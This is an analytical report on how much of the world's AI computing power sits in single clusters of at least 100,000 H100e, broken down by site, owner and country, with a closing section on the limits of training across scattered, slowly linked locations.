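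The additional chips could belong to the same network, form one or two more clusters of similar size, or sit in smaller groups that Amazon uses to serve Anthropic's customers. In the first two cases, all the chips on the campus would be in clusters above the threshold of 100,000 H100e. Amazon's clusters for ordinary cloud customers were much smaller in 2023, when it offered up to about 20,000 H100s in one network. Epoch AI thinks several of those clusters were probably close together.

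How much of a Google site works as one cluster depends on whether the data centre network between pods is good enough for a single job. A pod of Ironwood TPUs has about 21,500 H100e, and the links inside it are far faster than those to other pods. Google's Pryor site in Oklahoma would have about 30 such pods if all its chips were Ironwood. The whole site could be one cluster of 637,000 H100e if that network is good enough, but otherwise it would have no cluster above 25,000.

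Google's engineers clearly think that network is useful for training, given their claims about million-chip jobs and runs across several sites. Google has given the maximum size of each network design, but that does not show how many chips it has installed at Pryor or New Albany. The 134,000-chip Virgo network is unlikely to explain much of the November total because the TPU 8t was not yet on general sale, though Google may already have installed some for its own use.

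Google's GPU clusters for outside customers were similar in size to Meta's. A spokeswoman said in 2023 that the company could put up to 26,000 H100s in one cluster and was working on several such clusters in its largest regions.

### Training across campuses

Joining campuses affects the size of the largest possible job more than the share of chips in clusters of at least 100,000 H100e. Joining Fairwater Atlanta to Fairwater Wisconsin would create a cluster of 1.2 million H100e, larger than Abilene, but both sites already exceed the threshold on their own. Joining campuses raises the share only where at least one of them is too small to count separately, as with Google's three campuses around Omaha in March 2026.

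Companies spread training across sites mainly because they can't get enough power and land in one place, which is the reason Microsoft gives for building in Georgia as well as Wisconsin. Pilz and colleagues projected that, if trends continued, the leading system in 2030 would need 9 GW, more than any existing industrial site uses. They expected companies to avoid this power constraint by splitting training runs across several locations. Their definition of an AI supercomputer required a contiguous campus, so their list would count two linked sites separately.

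Reinforcement learning, a newer training method, needs less contact between sites. A model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts the model according to how well each attempt went. The attempts are independent, so distant data centres can produce them at different times and send back only the results. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* argues that this lets OpenAI use many large data centres around the United States to improve one model. Each site still needs good links within small groups of chips, but it doesn't need a fast network to other sites.

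If developers spent most of their computing power this way, the share of chips in single clusters would understate how much hardware they could use for one model. But pre-training, the initial stage of training on large amounts of text, still relies mainly on chips working in step. The estimates below count only chips on one campus, because the announcements by Google and Microsoft do not yet include a measured run across campuses.

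### Epoch AI's older list of clusters

A second source is Epoch AI's older dataset, which has a field named "Single cluster?". Epoch AI enters "Yes" if a source clearly implies one system on a continuous campus, joined by a high-bandwidth network, and nothing contradicts this. In the underlying paper, Pilz and colleagues included only systems with a "Yes" in their main analysis. They kept 389 of 501 systems (78%), so at least that many had a "Yes". They may have excluded the others for different reasons, such as doubts about whether they existed.

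Among the entries of at least 16,000 H100e that Epoch AI marks as existing, 13 have "Yes", four have "No" and four have "Unclear". Two of the 13 are successive phases of Colossus 1, and the table below includes only the later one.

| "Single cluster?" | Systems | Computing power (thousand H100e) | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 12 | 714 | 78% |
| No | 4 | 102 | 11% |
| Unclear | 4 | 95 | 10% |

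Some of the "Yes" entries rest on weak evidence. Epoch AI's researchers wrote that nearly everything known about Goodyear came from inference and rumour. Two Oracle entries, one CoreWeave entry and one from the cloud company NexGen are based on the largest cluster the seller advertised, and Epoch AI wasn't sure that Oracle had built either of its two. Without these five, systems with a "Yes" hold 468,000 H100e, or 51% of the total.

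The list also favours systems that someone has publicly called a cluster, because Pilz and colleagues found them by searching for such terms. A cloud company that fills an old data centre with unrelated groups of GPUs has no reason to announce it. None of the four Chinese systems in this group has a "Yes", so they look more divided than the others. Outsiders cannot check why, because Epoch AI hides their names and rounds their sizes.

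### Low, middle and high estimates

The estimates use the same threshold of 100,000 H100e and operational stock of about 37 million H100e as the undiscounted share for late November. The high estimate assumes that every listed site above the threshold is one cluster. These sites held about 13.7 million H100e if their share of the listed total was still 81%, as in March.

The low estimate counts chips only where there is a specific reason to think that a network of at least 100,000 H100e joins them. For Colossus 2, it assumes that each expansion forms at least one network about as large as the first, which had 110,000 B200s, or 278,000 H100e. The middle estimate is generally halfway between the other two, because the "Yes" entries with better evidence make up about half of the computing power in the older list. However, it counts Prometheus in full because Meta has described a network designed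 to join the buildings.

| Site | High (thousand H100e) | Middle | Low | Assumption for the low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475 | 1,475 | 1,475 | Each expansion has its own large network |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019 | 1,019 | 1,019 | Each building has one network |
| New Carlisle | 818 | 543 | 267 | Only the 400,000-chip cluster counts |
| Meta Prometheus | 770 | 770 | 253 | The network joins 100,000 GPUs |
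| Fairwater Atlanta | 769 | 769 | 769 | The whole site is one cluster, as Microsoft claims |
| Google Pryor | 637 | 319 | 0 | Each TPU pod is a separate cluster |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 450 | 450 | 450 | The whole site is one cluster, as Microsoft claims |
| Colossus 1 | 276 | 238 | 200 | The B200s have a separate network |
| Other sites of at least 100,000 H100e | 7,500 | 3,750 | 0 | All have smaller networks |
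| Total | 13,714 | 9,333 | 4,433 | |
| Share of the world's operational stock | 37% | 25% | 12% | |

The low estimate is almost certainly too low, because it assumes that none of the smaller sites has a large network. Some of them probably house clusters like Meta's 129,000 H100s, which would add 0.3 percentage points if Meta still runs them. The high estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that every cloud company has built one network across each of its campuses.

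More than half of the high estimate comes from the 7.5 million H100e at the other sites, so the middle estimate depends heavily on how much of that computing power is counted. Counting a quarter instead of half would lower the middle share to 20%, and counting three quarters would raise it to 30%. Better information about a few dozen medium-sized sites would therefore narrow the range more than further work on Colossus 2 or Fairwater.

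Whole sites with at least 250,000 H100e held about 25% of the world's stock. Under the low assumptions, the share falls by about two thirds to 9%, as it does at the 100,000 threshold. The 9% is made up of Colossus 2, the two Fairwater sites, the planned New Carlisle cluster and Prometheus, which is barely above the threshold at 253,000 H100e. At 500,000 H100e, the share falls much more sharply, from 15% to 2%, because Fairwater Atlanta would be the only single cluster left. Colossus 2 falls below that threshold if its expansions are separate networks of 278,000 H100e. If one network joins them all, the site would be the largest single cluster and would raise the low share at 500,000 to 6%.

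These ranges reflect only uncertainty about the networks. Errors in the stock and site estimates would affect all three columns. Scaling the middle estimate by Epoch AI's interval for its 46% coverage figure gives a range of 16% to 43%. That range doesn't account for large clusters at sites missing from the database.

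## Checking the result by owner and by country

A second way to estimate the share is to calculate how much of each chip owner's stock sits at its known large sites. At the end of 2025, the five largest hyperscalers had about 28% of their running computing power at sites in Epoch AI's database, and about 20% at sites of at least 100,000 H100e. For Google, the largest owner, the shares were 23% and 9%.

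### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs made up almost 4 million of that (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million).

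These figures assign chips to the company that holds them, regardless of who uses them. The chips at New Carlisle therefore count as Amazon's, even though Anthropic runs its models on them.

Nvidia's chips are harder to divide by owner than TPUs, because Nvidia sells to many companies and doesn't disclose each buyer's share. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that large cloud companies account for about half of its data centre revenue, then splits that half using analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, which is about 21% of data centre revenue. Meta comes to 11%, and Amazon and Google to 8% each.

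For 2025, Epoch AI adjusted these shares to fit the companies' spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centres. Epoch AI considered that unlikely and raised Meta to about 13%. It also raised Amazon and Google to about 9%, and Oracle from about 5% in 2024 to between 7% and 8%.

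Hyperscalers also get more chips for their money. If they pay a fraction d less than other buyers and make up a fraction h of the market, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the average buyer, is:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50% and d between 5% and 10%, this is 1.03 to 1.06, and Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts accordingly.

Subtracting the other makers' chips from the 20 million H100e delivered by the end of 2025 leaves roughly 13 million for Nvidia. About 0.4 million of those went to China through official channels. Applying the revenue shares to the rest gives Microsoft about 2.8 million H100e of Nvidia chips, Meta 1.6 million, Amazon and Google 1.1 million each, and Oracle 0.9 million. AMD chips add perhaps 0.5 million for Meta, 0.3 million for Microsoft and 0.1 million for Oracle. Amazon's own chips add 1.1 million.

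The five totals add up to about 13.5 million H100e, or 68% of the world's stock. The published share is 71%, so the totals may be slightly low. They also don't fit Epoch AI's statement that SpaceXAI's 550,000 H100e is a seventh to a quarter of the Nvidia computing power of each of the four largest hyperscalers. That would give each hyperscaler 2.2 to 3.9 million H100e of Nvidia chips, but Google's total leaves room for only about 1 million besides its TPUs.

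### Known sites against holdings

The ownership data count chips on delivery, while the site data count chips that are running. Assuming a one-quarter lag between delivery and operation, about 80% of the world's delivered computing power was running at the end of 2025. The table applies that fraction to each hyperscaler's delivered computing power. The site columns use Epoch AI's last estimate for each site on or before 31 December 2025, taken from its June 2026 table. All quantities are in millions of H100e.

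| Owner | Delivered | Running | At listed sites | Share of running | At sites of 100,000 H100e or more | Share of running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.94 | 23% | 0.35 | 9% |
| Microsoft | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.81 | 32% | 0.73 | 29% |
| Amazon | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.68 | 38% | 0.68 | 38% |
| Meta | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.26 | 15% | 0.17 | 10% |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 36% | 0.25 | 31% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 | by definition nearly all | 0.55 | by definition nearly all |
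| Everyone else | 5.9 | 4.6 | 0.22 | 5% | 0 | 0% |
| World | 20.0 | 16.0 | 3.75 | 23% | 2.73 | 17% |

Two sites with a combined 95,000 H100e, STACK's in Virginia and DayOne's in Malaysia, have no named chip owner and fall under "everyone else". If Meta owned the chips at the STACK site, its listed share would rise from 15% to 19%.

#### Google's missing 3 million

Google had 11 listed sites running at the end of 2025, and only New Albany (210,000 H100e) and Columbus (140,000) were above 100,000. Google was probably running another 3.1 million H100e elsewhere.

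Errors in the estimates can't explain most of this gap. Even if the TPU total were at the bottom of its interval, chips took two quarters to start work, and every Google site were 35% larger than listed (the size of Epoch AI's later correction for Omaha), the listed sites would hold only half of Google's running chips. If the TPU total were at the top of its interval and chips started work immediately, the listed sites would hold 17%.

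Undiscovered campuses are also unlikely to account for most of it. Google would need about 36 more sites, each as large as the average of the 11 known ones. Epoch AI could have missed a few, but hardly that many, in a country where companies need permits and local newspapers report on construction. The chips are more likely to be in Google's older data centres, since Epoch AI mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024.

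Google also has less reason than a pure AI developer to gather its chips in a few places. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists three uses for a hyperscaler's chips: renting them to cloud customers, supplying its own AI laboratory, and running products such as search and advertising. It does not establish which uses the most chips. Search and advertising need many chips, but only in small linked groups.

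The balance may be shifting toward Google's listed sites, which had about 1.7 million H100e by 11 June 2026. That was up roughly 80% in under six months, while the world's operational stock grew by about 50%. Part of the difference arises because the list is mostly new sites, which grow fastest.

#### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta is the clearest case of a large cluster missing from the list. Its cluster of 129,000 H100s was running by late 2024, but no Meta site in the June table started before October 2025. Meta built the cluster in older data centres, the kind of site that a database of new buildings would miss. Adding it would raise the share of Meta's chips in sites of at least 100,000 H100e from 10% to 18%.

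Microsoft's chips are more concentrated than Google's. Fairwater Atlanta, Goodyear and a site that Epoch AI calls Project Osmium held 29% of Microsoft's running computing power. Fairwater Wisconsin and the planned expansion in Atlanta would add about 0.8 million H100e by mid-June 2026, a third of what Microsoft was running at the end of 2025.

Amazon's 38% combines two very different fleets, Trainium and Nvidia. Its two listed campuses, New Carlisle and Madison, had 680,000 H100e, equivalent to about 1 million Trainium2 chips, or over 70% of the 1.4 million that Amazon announced in February 2026. If both campuses hold only Trainium, none of Amazon's Nvidia chips, which provide about half of its computing power, were at a listed site. Amazon rents Nvidia chips to ordinary cloud customers in many regions, but built the two Trainium campuses for a single AI company.

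#### CoreWeave

The comparison is cleaner for CoreWeave because it reports the power capacity of its running data centres, so no assumption about lag is needed. That capacity reached 850 MW at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts into about 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e. The resulting estimate of rental income, $4.9 billion, is close to the $5.1 billion that CoreWeave earned in 2025.

The June table listed only one CoreWeave site running at that date, in Denton, Texas, with 40,000 H100e. It therefore missed 95% of the chips of a company that does little besides renting out AI chips. The missing chips needed about 800 MW, and CoreWeave could have housed them in a dozen or two sites below the size that Epoch AI finds easily. Some may have held single clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs, which would count at a threshold of 50,000 H100e but not at 100,000.

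#### What the owners' totals imply

The gap between holdings and known sites therefore contains both scattered chips and undiscovered sites, but scattered chips probably make up most of it. For the same date, Epoch AI's September list showed about 30% more computing power than its June list. If the December 2025 total rose by as much, it would reach 4.9 million H100e, still only 30% of the running stock.

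If all five hyperscalers had concentrated their chips as heavily as Amazon, they would have had 4.1 million H100e at sites of at least 100,000 H100e. Adding SpaceXAI's chips at such sites brings the world share to 29%, compared with 17% from the listed sites. The 29% is a rough upper bound, because few other customers need a campus as large as those Amazon built for Anthropic.

### Where the check is circular

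The comparison is uninformative for SpaceXAI because Epoch AI takes the company's holdings from its own estimates of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which guarantees a 100% match. SpaceXAI also owns a small cluster in Atlanta, and some of its chips may be waiting for installation. Leaving the company out of both sides of the comparison lowers the world's listed share at the end of 2025 from 23% to 21%.

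The problem is smaller for Amazon now that Epoch AI no longer extrapolates Amazon's Trainium total from the two campuses. But both sides of the comparison now depend on Amazon's own statements, because the cooling model doesn't work on its buildings. By late March 2026 the two campuses had 900,000 H100e, equivalent to 1.35 million Trainium2 chips, nearly all of the 1.4 million Amazon had announced. Some of the chips are presumably the newer Trainium3. If none are, either the site estimates are too high or Amazon has almost no Trainium2 chips anywhere else.

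Epoch AI also uses Abilene to test its estimate for Oracle. It calculates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025 and that about half, 250,000, had gone to Abilene by September. But the June table shows only 127,000 running there in September and 250,000 on 24 December. At the lower figure, a quarter of Oracle's purchases would have been running at Abilene. The rest of the 250,000 may have been on site but not yet running.

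The check becomes harder after 2025 because Google no longer owns every TPU. Anthropic placed $21 billion of orders for Ironwood chips with Broadcom, and Broadcom's chief executive described 1 GW of TPUs for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI converts that to about 600,000 chips and expects Anthropic to own 10% to 20% of the year's TPU production. Counting Anthropic's TPUs as Google's would make Google's chips look more scattered than they are.

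### The distribution by country

Chips are not always in their owner's country, because American companies build data centres abroad. Epoch AI locates chips using customs records and estimates of domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there.

The American share rose from 60% to 63% a year in 2022 to 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI data cited in an investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. Weighting the 2022 to 2025 figures by deliveries gives about 69% for all the chips delivered by the end of 2025. Those are the chips that were running on 31 March 2026, so the earlier site tally for that date can be split by country.

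| Location | Operational stock (million H100e) | At listed sites | Share | At sites of 100,000 H100e or more | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13.9 | 4.49 | 32% | 3.58 | 26% |
| China | 2.0 | 0.13 | 6% | 0.13 | 6% |
| Elsewhere | 4.2 | 0.32 | 8% | 0.28 | 7% |

The United States had 69% of the stock but 91% of the computing power at listed sites. The only listed sites outside the United States were DayOne's in Malaysia, Oracle's in Indonesia and Alibaba's in China. If chips in other countries were as concentrated as those in the United States, the share of the world's stock in sites that meet the 100,000 H100e threshold would have been 26% instead of 20%. Six percentage points is therefore a reasonable upper limit on what large foreign sites that Epoch AI has not found would add.

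Ownership and location data suggest that American cloud companies own many of the chips abroad. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI owned at least 78% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, about nine percentage points more than the share located in the United States. That would put at least 1.8 million H100e of American-owned chips in other countries. The only foreign site then listed with a named American owner was Oracle's in Indonesia, with 40,000 H100e. The two datasets use different methods, so errors in either could account for part of the nine-point gap.

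### How much China has

Estimates of China's total differ mainly in which chips they include. Chinese companies owned about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report on Epoch AI's data, which Chip Briefing's *Weekly* summarised. That is nearly 6% of the world's stock and excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 H100e by then, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the 660,000 gives 1.8 million, or 9%, which is close to the 10% from the import data. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is far larger than the 0.17 million H100e suggested by Malaysia's trade records because it also covers other routes.

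Epoch AI says its smuggling estimate is somewhat higher than those of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, though the ranges overlap. Bernstein estimated that China's AI computing power was 14% of America's in 2025, the same ratio as 10% to 72%.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, put China's total access at 4.6 million H100e in 2026, according to the Russian trade publication ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. About 1 million of that was through foreign clouds. The remaining 3.6 million, inside China, would be about 9% of the 39 million H100e delivered worldwide by the end of September. Rented chips are counted in the country where they are installed, so a Chinese developer could use a large cluster in Malaysia without it appearing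 in the count for China.

### Large sites in China

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is the best-documented large site in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100e of computing power and 170 MW of IT power. That was 7% of the computing power at Colossus 2 when the analysis was published on 6 November, but 5.5% after Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100e later that month.

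Construction began in October 2023, and the first AI building was operating by June 2025 with 19,000 H100e. A second building brought the campus to 41,000 in May 2026, and a third doubled that in August. Epoch AI dated these starts partly from the coloured smears that spinning fan blades leave in satellite images. It expects a fourth building to bring the campus to 104,000 H100e in late December 2026, after a local government notice of its completion in September. A fifth, expected in February 2028, would raise the total to 141,000.

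The Spanish technology site Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B at Horinger. At 0.76 H100e each, the 910Cs account for nearly all of the 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI checked its power estimate against the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW), each of which is large enough to power the three running buildings.

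Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power, 40% of the figure for Colossus 2. Matching Colossus 2 with Horinger's 910C chips would take about 1.9 million of them and 3.1 GW. Huawei expects to ship around 1.5 million AI chips of all kinds in 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Chip Briefing.

Horinger currently counts as a frontier-scale cluster at a threshold of 50,000 H100e but not at 100,000. Epoch AI multiplies the buildings' capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding development zone. If the existing buildings were full, Horinger would have about 107,000 H100e and pass the higher threshold. But the buildings stand in separate zones, and the largest has about 40,000 H100e. If each zone has its own network, none would meet even the lower threshold.

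Alibaba's Zhangbei site, the only Chinese one in the March tally, shows how much chip type matters. With 213,000 H20s, it would have nearly as many chips as Colossus 1, but Epoch AI's corrected estimate of 32,000 H100e is about a ninth of Colossus 1's computing power. China as a whole received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% by computing power, according to Banyan Hill.

For the same reason, a count of Chinese clusters with more than 10,000 chips, a common Chinese definition of a large cluster, would be a poor measure of frontier scale. Ten thousand 910Cs equal only about 7,600 H100e, and ten thousand H20s about 1,500. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether the delivery company Meituan could plausibly have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, as the company claims. Even that many chips would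 equal no more than about 38,000 H100e if they were 910Cs.

Larger Chinese clusters are in preparation. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by TechNode (2026). Epoch AI's projection for the last Horinger building implies about 0.5 H100e per 950DT, so DeepSeek's chips would equal roughly 80,000 H100e, as much as Horinger has now. DeepSeek plans to use the chips to serve users and has no current plans to train on them. Huawei's campus at Wuhu could reach 151,000 H100e by the end of 2027, according to Xataka.

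### Why the list has few sites outside the US

This is partly because fewer large sites exist. The United States receives most of the world's chips, and the companies building the largest training sites are American. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, which limits how many large clusters China can build from domestic chips.

Outsiders also have less evidence about sites outside the United States. Permits, utility statements and stock market filings provide many of the details about American sites. For Horinger, Epoch AI had to rely on satellite images, estimates of Huawei's sales and occasional notices from local government. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charted Epoch AI's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. It left China out of its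 chart of planned clusters.

Owners of smuggled chips have a further reason to stay hidden. One smuggling allegation concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that reportedly had tens of thousands fewer Nvidia chips in its data centres than it had ordered. If all 660,000 smuggled H100e were in clusters of more than 100,000 H100e that Epoch AI had not found, the world share in March 2026 would be about three percentage points higher. That is unlikely, because Epoch AI finds that most smuggled chips passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies, which would tend to spread them among many buyers.

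Government-backed projects outside the United States and China are another gap. Nvidia calls this business "sovereign AI" and says it made up 15% of its data centre revenue in 2025, mainly from customers based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. That share of Nvidia's 2025 sales would be more than 1 million H100e. Those chips are spread over at least five countries and many local cloud companies, so they could fill only a few sites above 100,000 H100e, even if each country put all its chips in one place.

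## What is in the remainder and why it is hard to pool

About 54% of the world's operational stock, or 20 million H100e, was outside the sites in Epoch AI's database in December 2026. The five largest hyperscalers probably own nearly two thirds of this remainder, and Chinese companies, smaller cloud firms, other businesses and governments own the rest. Engineers can train one model on chips in many places, but the best-documented large run across independent owners used at most about 160 GPUs at a time, which had less than a three-thousandth of Colossus 2's computing power.

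### Who holds the remainder

At the end of 2025, about 12.2 million H100e were running outside the sites that Epoch AI had listed by June 2026, according to the earlier comparison of owners' holdings with known sites.

| Owner | Running outside listed sites (million H100e) | Share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest hyperscalers | 7.8 | 64% |
| Chinese companies, including smuggled chips | 1.4 | 11% |
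| CoreWeave | 0.7 | 6% |
| Everyone else | 2.3 | 19% |

The Chinese figure assumes that 80% of the 1.8 million H100e delivered were running, and that very few were at listed sites.

Of the hyperscalers' 7.8 million, Google had 3.1 million, Microsoft 1.7 million, Meta 1.4 million, Amazon 1.1 million and Oracle 0.5 million. Most of these chips are probably in the older data centres missing from the database. Many serve ordinary cloud regions, the groups of data centres from which the companies rent out computers in each part of the world. Outsiders don't know how the chips are divided among buildings, so one region could have a few thousand GPUs or a hundred thousand.

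Some of the remainder is in large sites that Epoch AI had not yet found. The sites it added by September account for at most 1.1 million H100e, or 9% of the remainder. This is an upper limit because part of the 1.1 million came from corrections to known sites. The capacity of large sites that are still missing is harder to estimate, but the earlier comparison between countries implies that the foreign ones had at most about 1.2 million H100e in March 2026.

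Many of the other chips may be in data centres below 100 MW, which are harder for Epoch AI to find. At 1,100 H100e per megawatt of IT power, the 20 million H100e outside the database would fill about 180 sites of 100 MW, or 900 sites of 20 MW. The real number of sites is probably higher, because older chips provide less computing power per megawatt.

#### Smaller clouds and companies' own servers

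The 2.3 million H100e in the last row of the table are the least certain part of the remainder. They include chips held by smaller cloud firms, companies that run their own servers, universities and governments. The only estimate for the whole group comes from subtracting everyone else's chips from the total, so it contains the errors in all the other estimates.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts Nvidia GPUs by owner from public sources, which gives some idea of how large these owners' clusters are. Outside the hyperscalers, SpaceXAI and CoreWeave, the largest clusters it lists include Tesla's Cortex, with the equivalent of about 66,000 H100s (H100e), and 24,000 Hopper GPUs at the cloud firm Voltage Park. Deutsche Telekom has 10,000 Blackwell GPUs in Munich, or about 25,000 H100e. SoftBank in Japan and Naver Cloud in South Korea have 4,000 Blackwells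 each, and E2E Networks in India has 1,024. All of these clusters are below the 100,000 H100e threshold, most of them far below.

The index can't be scaled up to the whole group, because it covers so few chips. It lists 460,904 Hopper GPUs in operation, about 12% of the 4 million that Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped by October 2025. For Blackwell the figure is about 120,000, or 4% of 3 million. Air Street Press doesn't estimate the size of undisclosed cloud fleets, so the index leaves out most hyperscaler chips. In July 2026 the index also still listed about 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 as being installed, nine months after Epoch AI's date for the start of that cluster.

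Epoch AI's older list of clusters had the same problem, although by early 2025 it accepted systems with as few as 1,000 H100s' worth of computing power. Epoch AI estimated that the list included 20% to 37% of H100s, 18% of AMD's MI300X GPUs and 12% of A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100. The remaining 63% to 80% of H100s were in smaller clusters, in clusters not publicly described, or not yet installed, and the coverage figures don't show how many were in each group. The list included only 20% of Microsoft's chips, and Microsoft certainly has many clusters above 1,000 GPUs, so secrecy must explain much of the gap.

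#### Universities, governments and old chips

Supercomputers at universities and government laboratories are the easiest part of the remainder to count, because their operators usually publish exact chip counts. Germany's JUPITER, for example, has 23,536 Hopper GPUs.

Pilz and colleagues found that the public sector had less than 20% of the computing power in their dataset in 2025. The dataset covers 10% to 20% of the world's total, so if it included nearly every public machine, the public sector had at most 2% to 4% of the world's computing power, or under 0.3 million H100e in March 2025. The true figure could be somewhat higher, since the Top500 ranking relies on voluntary submissions and Chinese machines are poorly covered. New machines could also raise the public total quickly. Solstice and Equinox, which are planned for Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, would together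 have 110,000 Blackwell GPUs, or about 280,000 H100e.

Old chips also make up little of the remainder. Makers had delivered only about 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2023, which would be 8% of the remainder even if every chip still worked and none were at a listed site. Most of the scattered chips are therefore recent, and a developer who wanted to pool them would have more trouble with their locations, owners and existing workloads than with their age.

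### Slow links and small memories

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, distinguishes two ways of training a model across several sites. In the first, hyperscalers link a few large clusters, as in the 10 GW run across a dozen sites that Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes. In the second, many independent participants pool small groups of chips over the internet. The remainder falls between the two, because most of it belongs to companies with private networks between their data centres, but each location has far fewer chips than a frontier campus.

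The main technical obstacle is the speed of the links over which copies of the model combine their adjustments after each step. The time for one exchange is roughly:

Time = 2 × number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ link speed

The factor of 2 covers sending and receiving. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) applies this to DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, using 32 bits per parameter and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mb/s). The exchange totals about 43 trillion bits. The table shows how long it takes over several links.

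| Link | Speed (Gb/s) | Time for one exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Home upload | 0.06 | 8 days |
| Fast office connection | 1 | 12 hours |
| Google's link between US regions in a 2026 test | up to 5 | 2.4 hours |
| Network card of one GPU in a GB300 rack | 800 | 54 seconds |
| All 72 network cards in a GB300 rack | 57,600 | 0.75 seconds |

DeepSeek-V3's training took about 235,000 updates. Over the home connection, the exchanges alone would take some 5,000 years. Finishing in 100 days would leave 37 seconds for each update, including the computation. The rack would spend 2% of that time on the exchange, but the office connection would be over a thousand times too slow. *Decentralized Training Looms*, a blog post by Pluralis, a company that develops training over the internet, puts the usual gap between internet and data centre links at 100 to 1,000 times.

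Each location that trains its own copy also needs enough memory for the whole model. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 GB, more than the 640 GB in a server with eight H100s. Training also stores gradients (the proposed adjustments to the parameters) and the training algorithm's running averages, which together need several times as much memory as the parameters. An owner with one or two such servers therefore could not take part.

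Splitting one copy of the model between locations avoids this, but then the locations have to exchange intermediate results within every step. These exchanges are less of a problem for larger models, because the computation per step grows with the square of the model's width, while the traffic grows only in proportion to the width. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis compressed the intermediate results by up to 100 times and trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece, reports that in June 2026 Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of GPUs, from high-end machines to gaming cards. A trillion-parameter model is 125 times as large.

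### Exchanging updates less often

The most successful answer to slow links is DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each location trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, H, without contacting the others. All locations then compare their parameters with those they had at the last exchange, average the differences, and treat the average as one large update to the shared model:

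Average change = (1 ÷ M) × sum over M locations of (shared parameters − local parameters after H steps)

If H is 100, the locations exchange data one hundredth as often. Developers can cut traffic further by storing each number in fewer bits or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later. A variant called Streaming DiLoCo sends the model piece by piece while the chips keep computing.

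Waiting longer between exchanges lets the copies drift apart, which makes the final model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measured this trade-off with eight participants on simulated 100 Mb/s connections. It reported perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Steps between exchanges | Time the chips spent computing | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 18.7 |
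| 500 | 74% | 22.7 |
| 1,000 | 85% | 28.2 |

With 16 participants and an exchange every 100 steps, the chips spent only 21% of the time computing, and perplexity rose to 20.0. Both the waiting and the loss of quality grew with the number of participants. The paper's method removes much of the waiting by not making participants stop for every exchange, but it slightly raises perplexity.

Epoch AI gives a rule of thumb for the loss of quality, based on earlier experiments by Google researchers. A run spread over eight locations needs 1.5 times as much computation as a run at one location to reach the same result, which is equivalent to losing a third of the computation. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run across 10,000 locations would need about six times as much computation as a run in one cluster. The next table applies this rule to a pool of 100,000 H100e.

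| Locations in the pool | H100e per location | Equivalent single cluster (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 64,000 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 41,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 26,000 |
| 5,000 | 20 | 19,000 |

These numbers are a rough guide, because the experiments covered only a few locations and the table extrapolates to thousands. They also leave out time lost waiting for slow links. Still, they suggest that ten medium-sized clusters would be far more useful for training than thousands of single servers with the same total computing power. That favours the hyperscalers' regional data centres over companies' server rooms.

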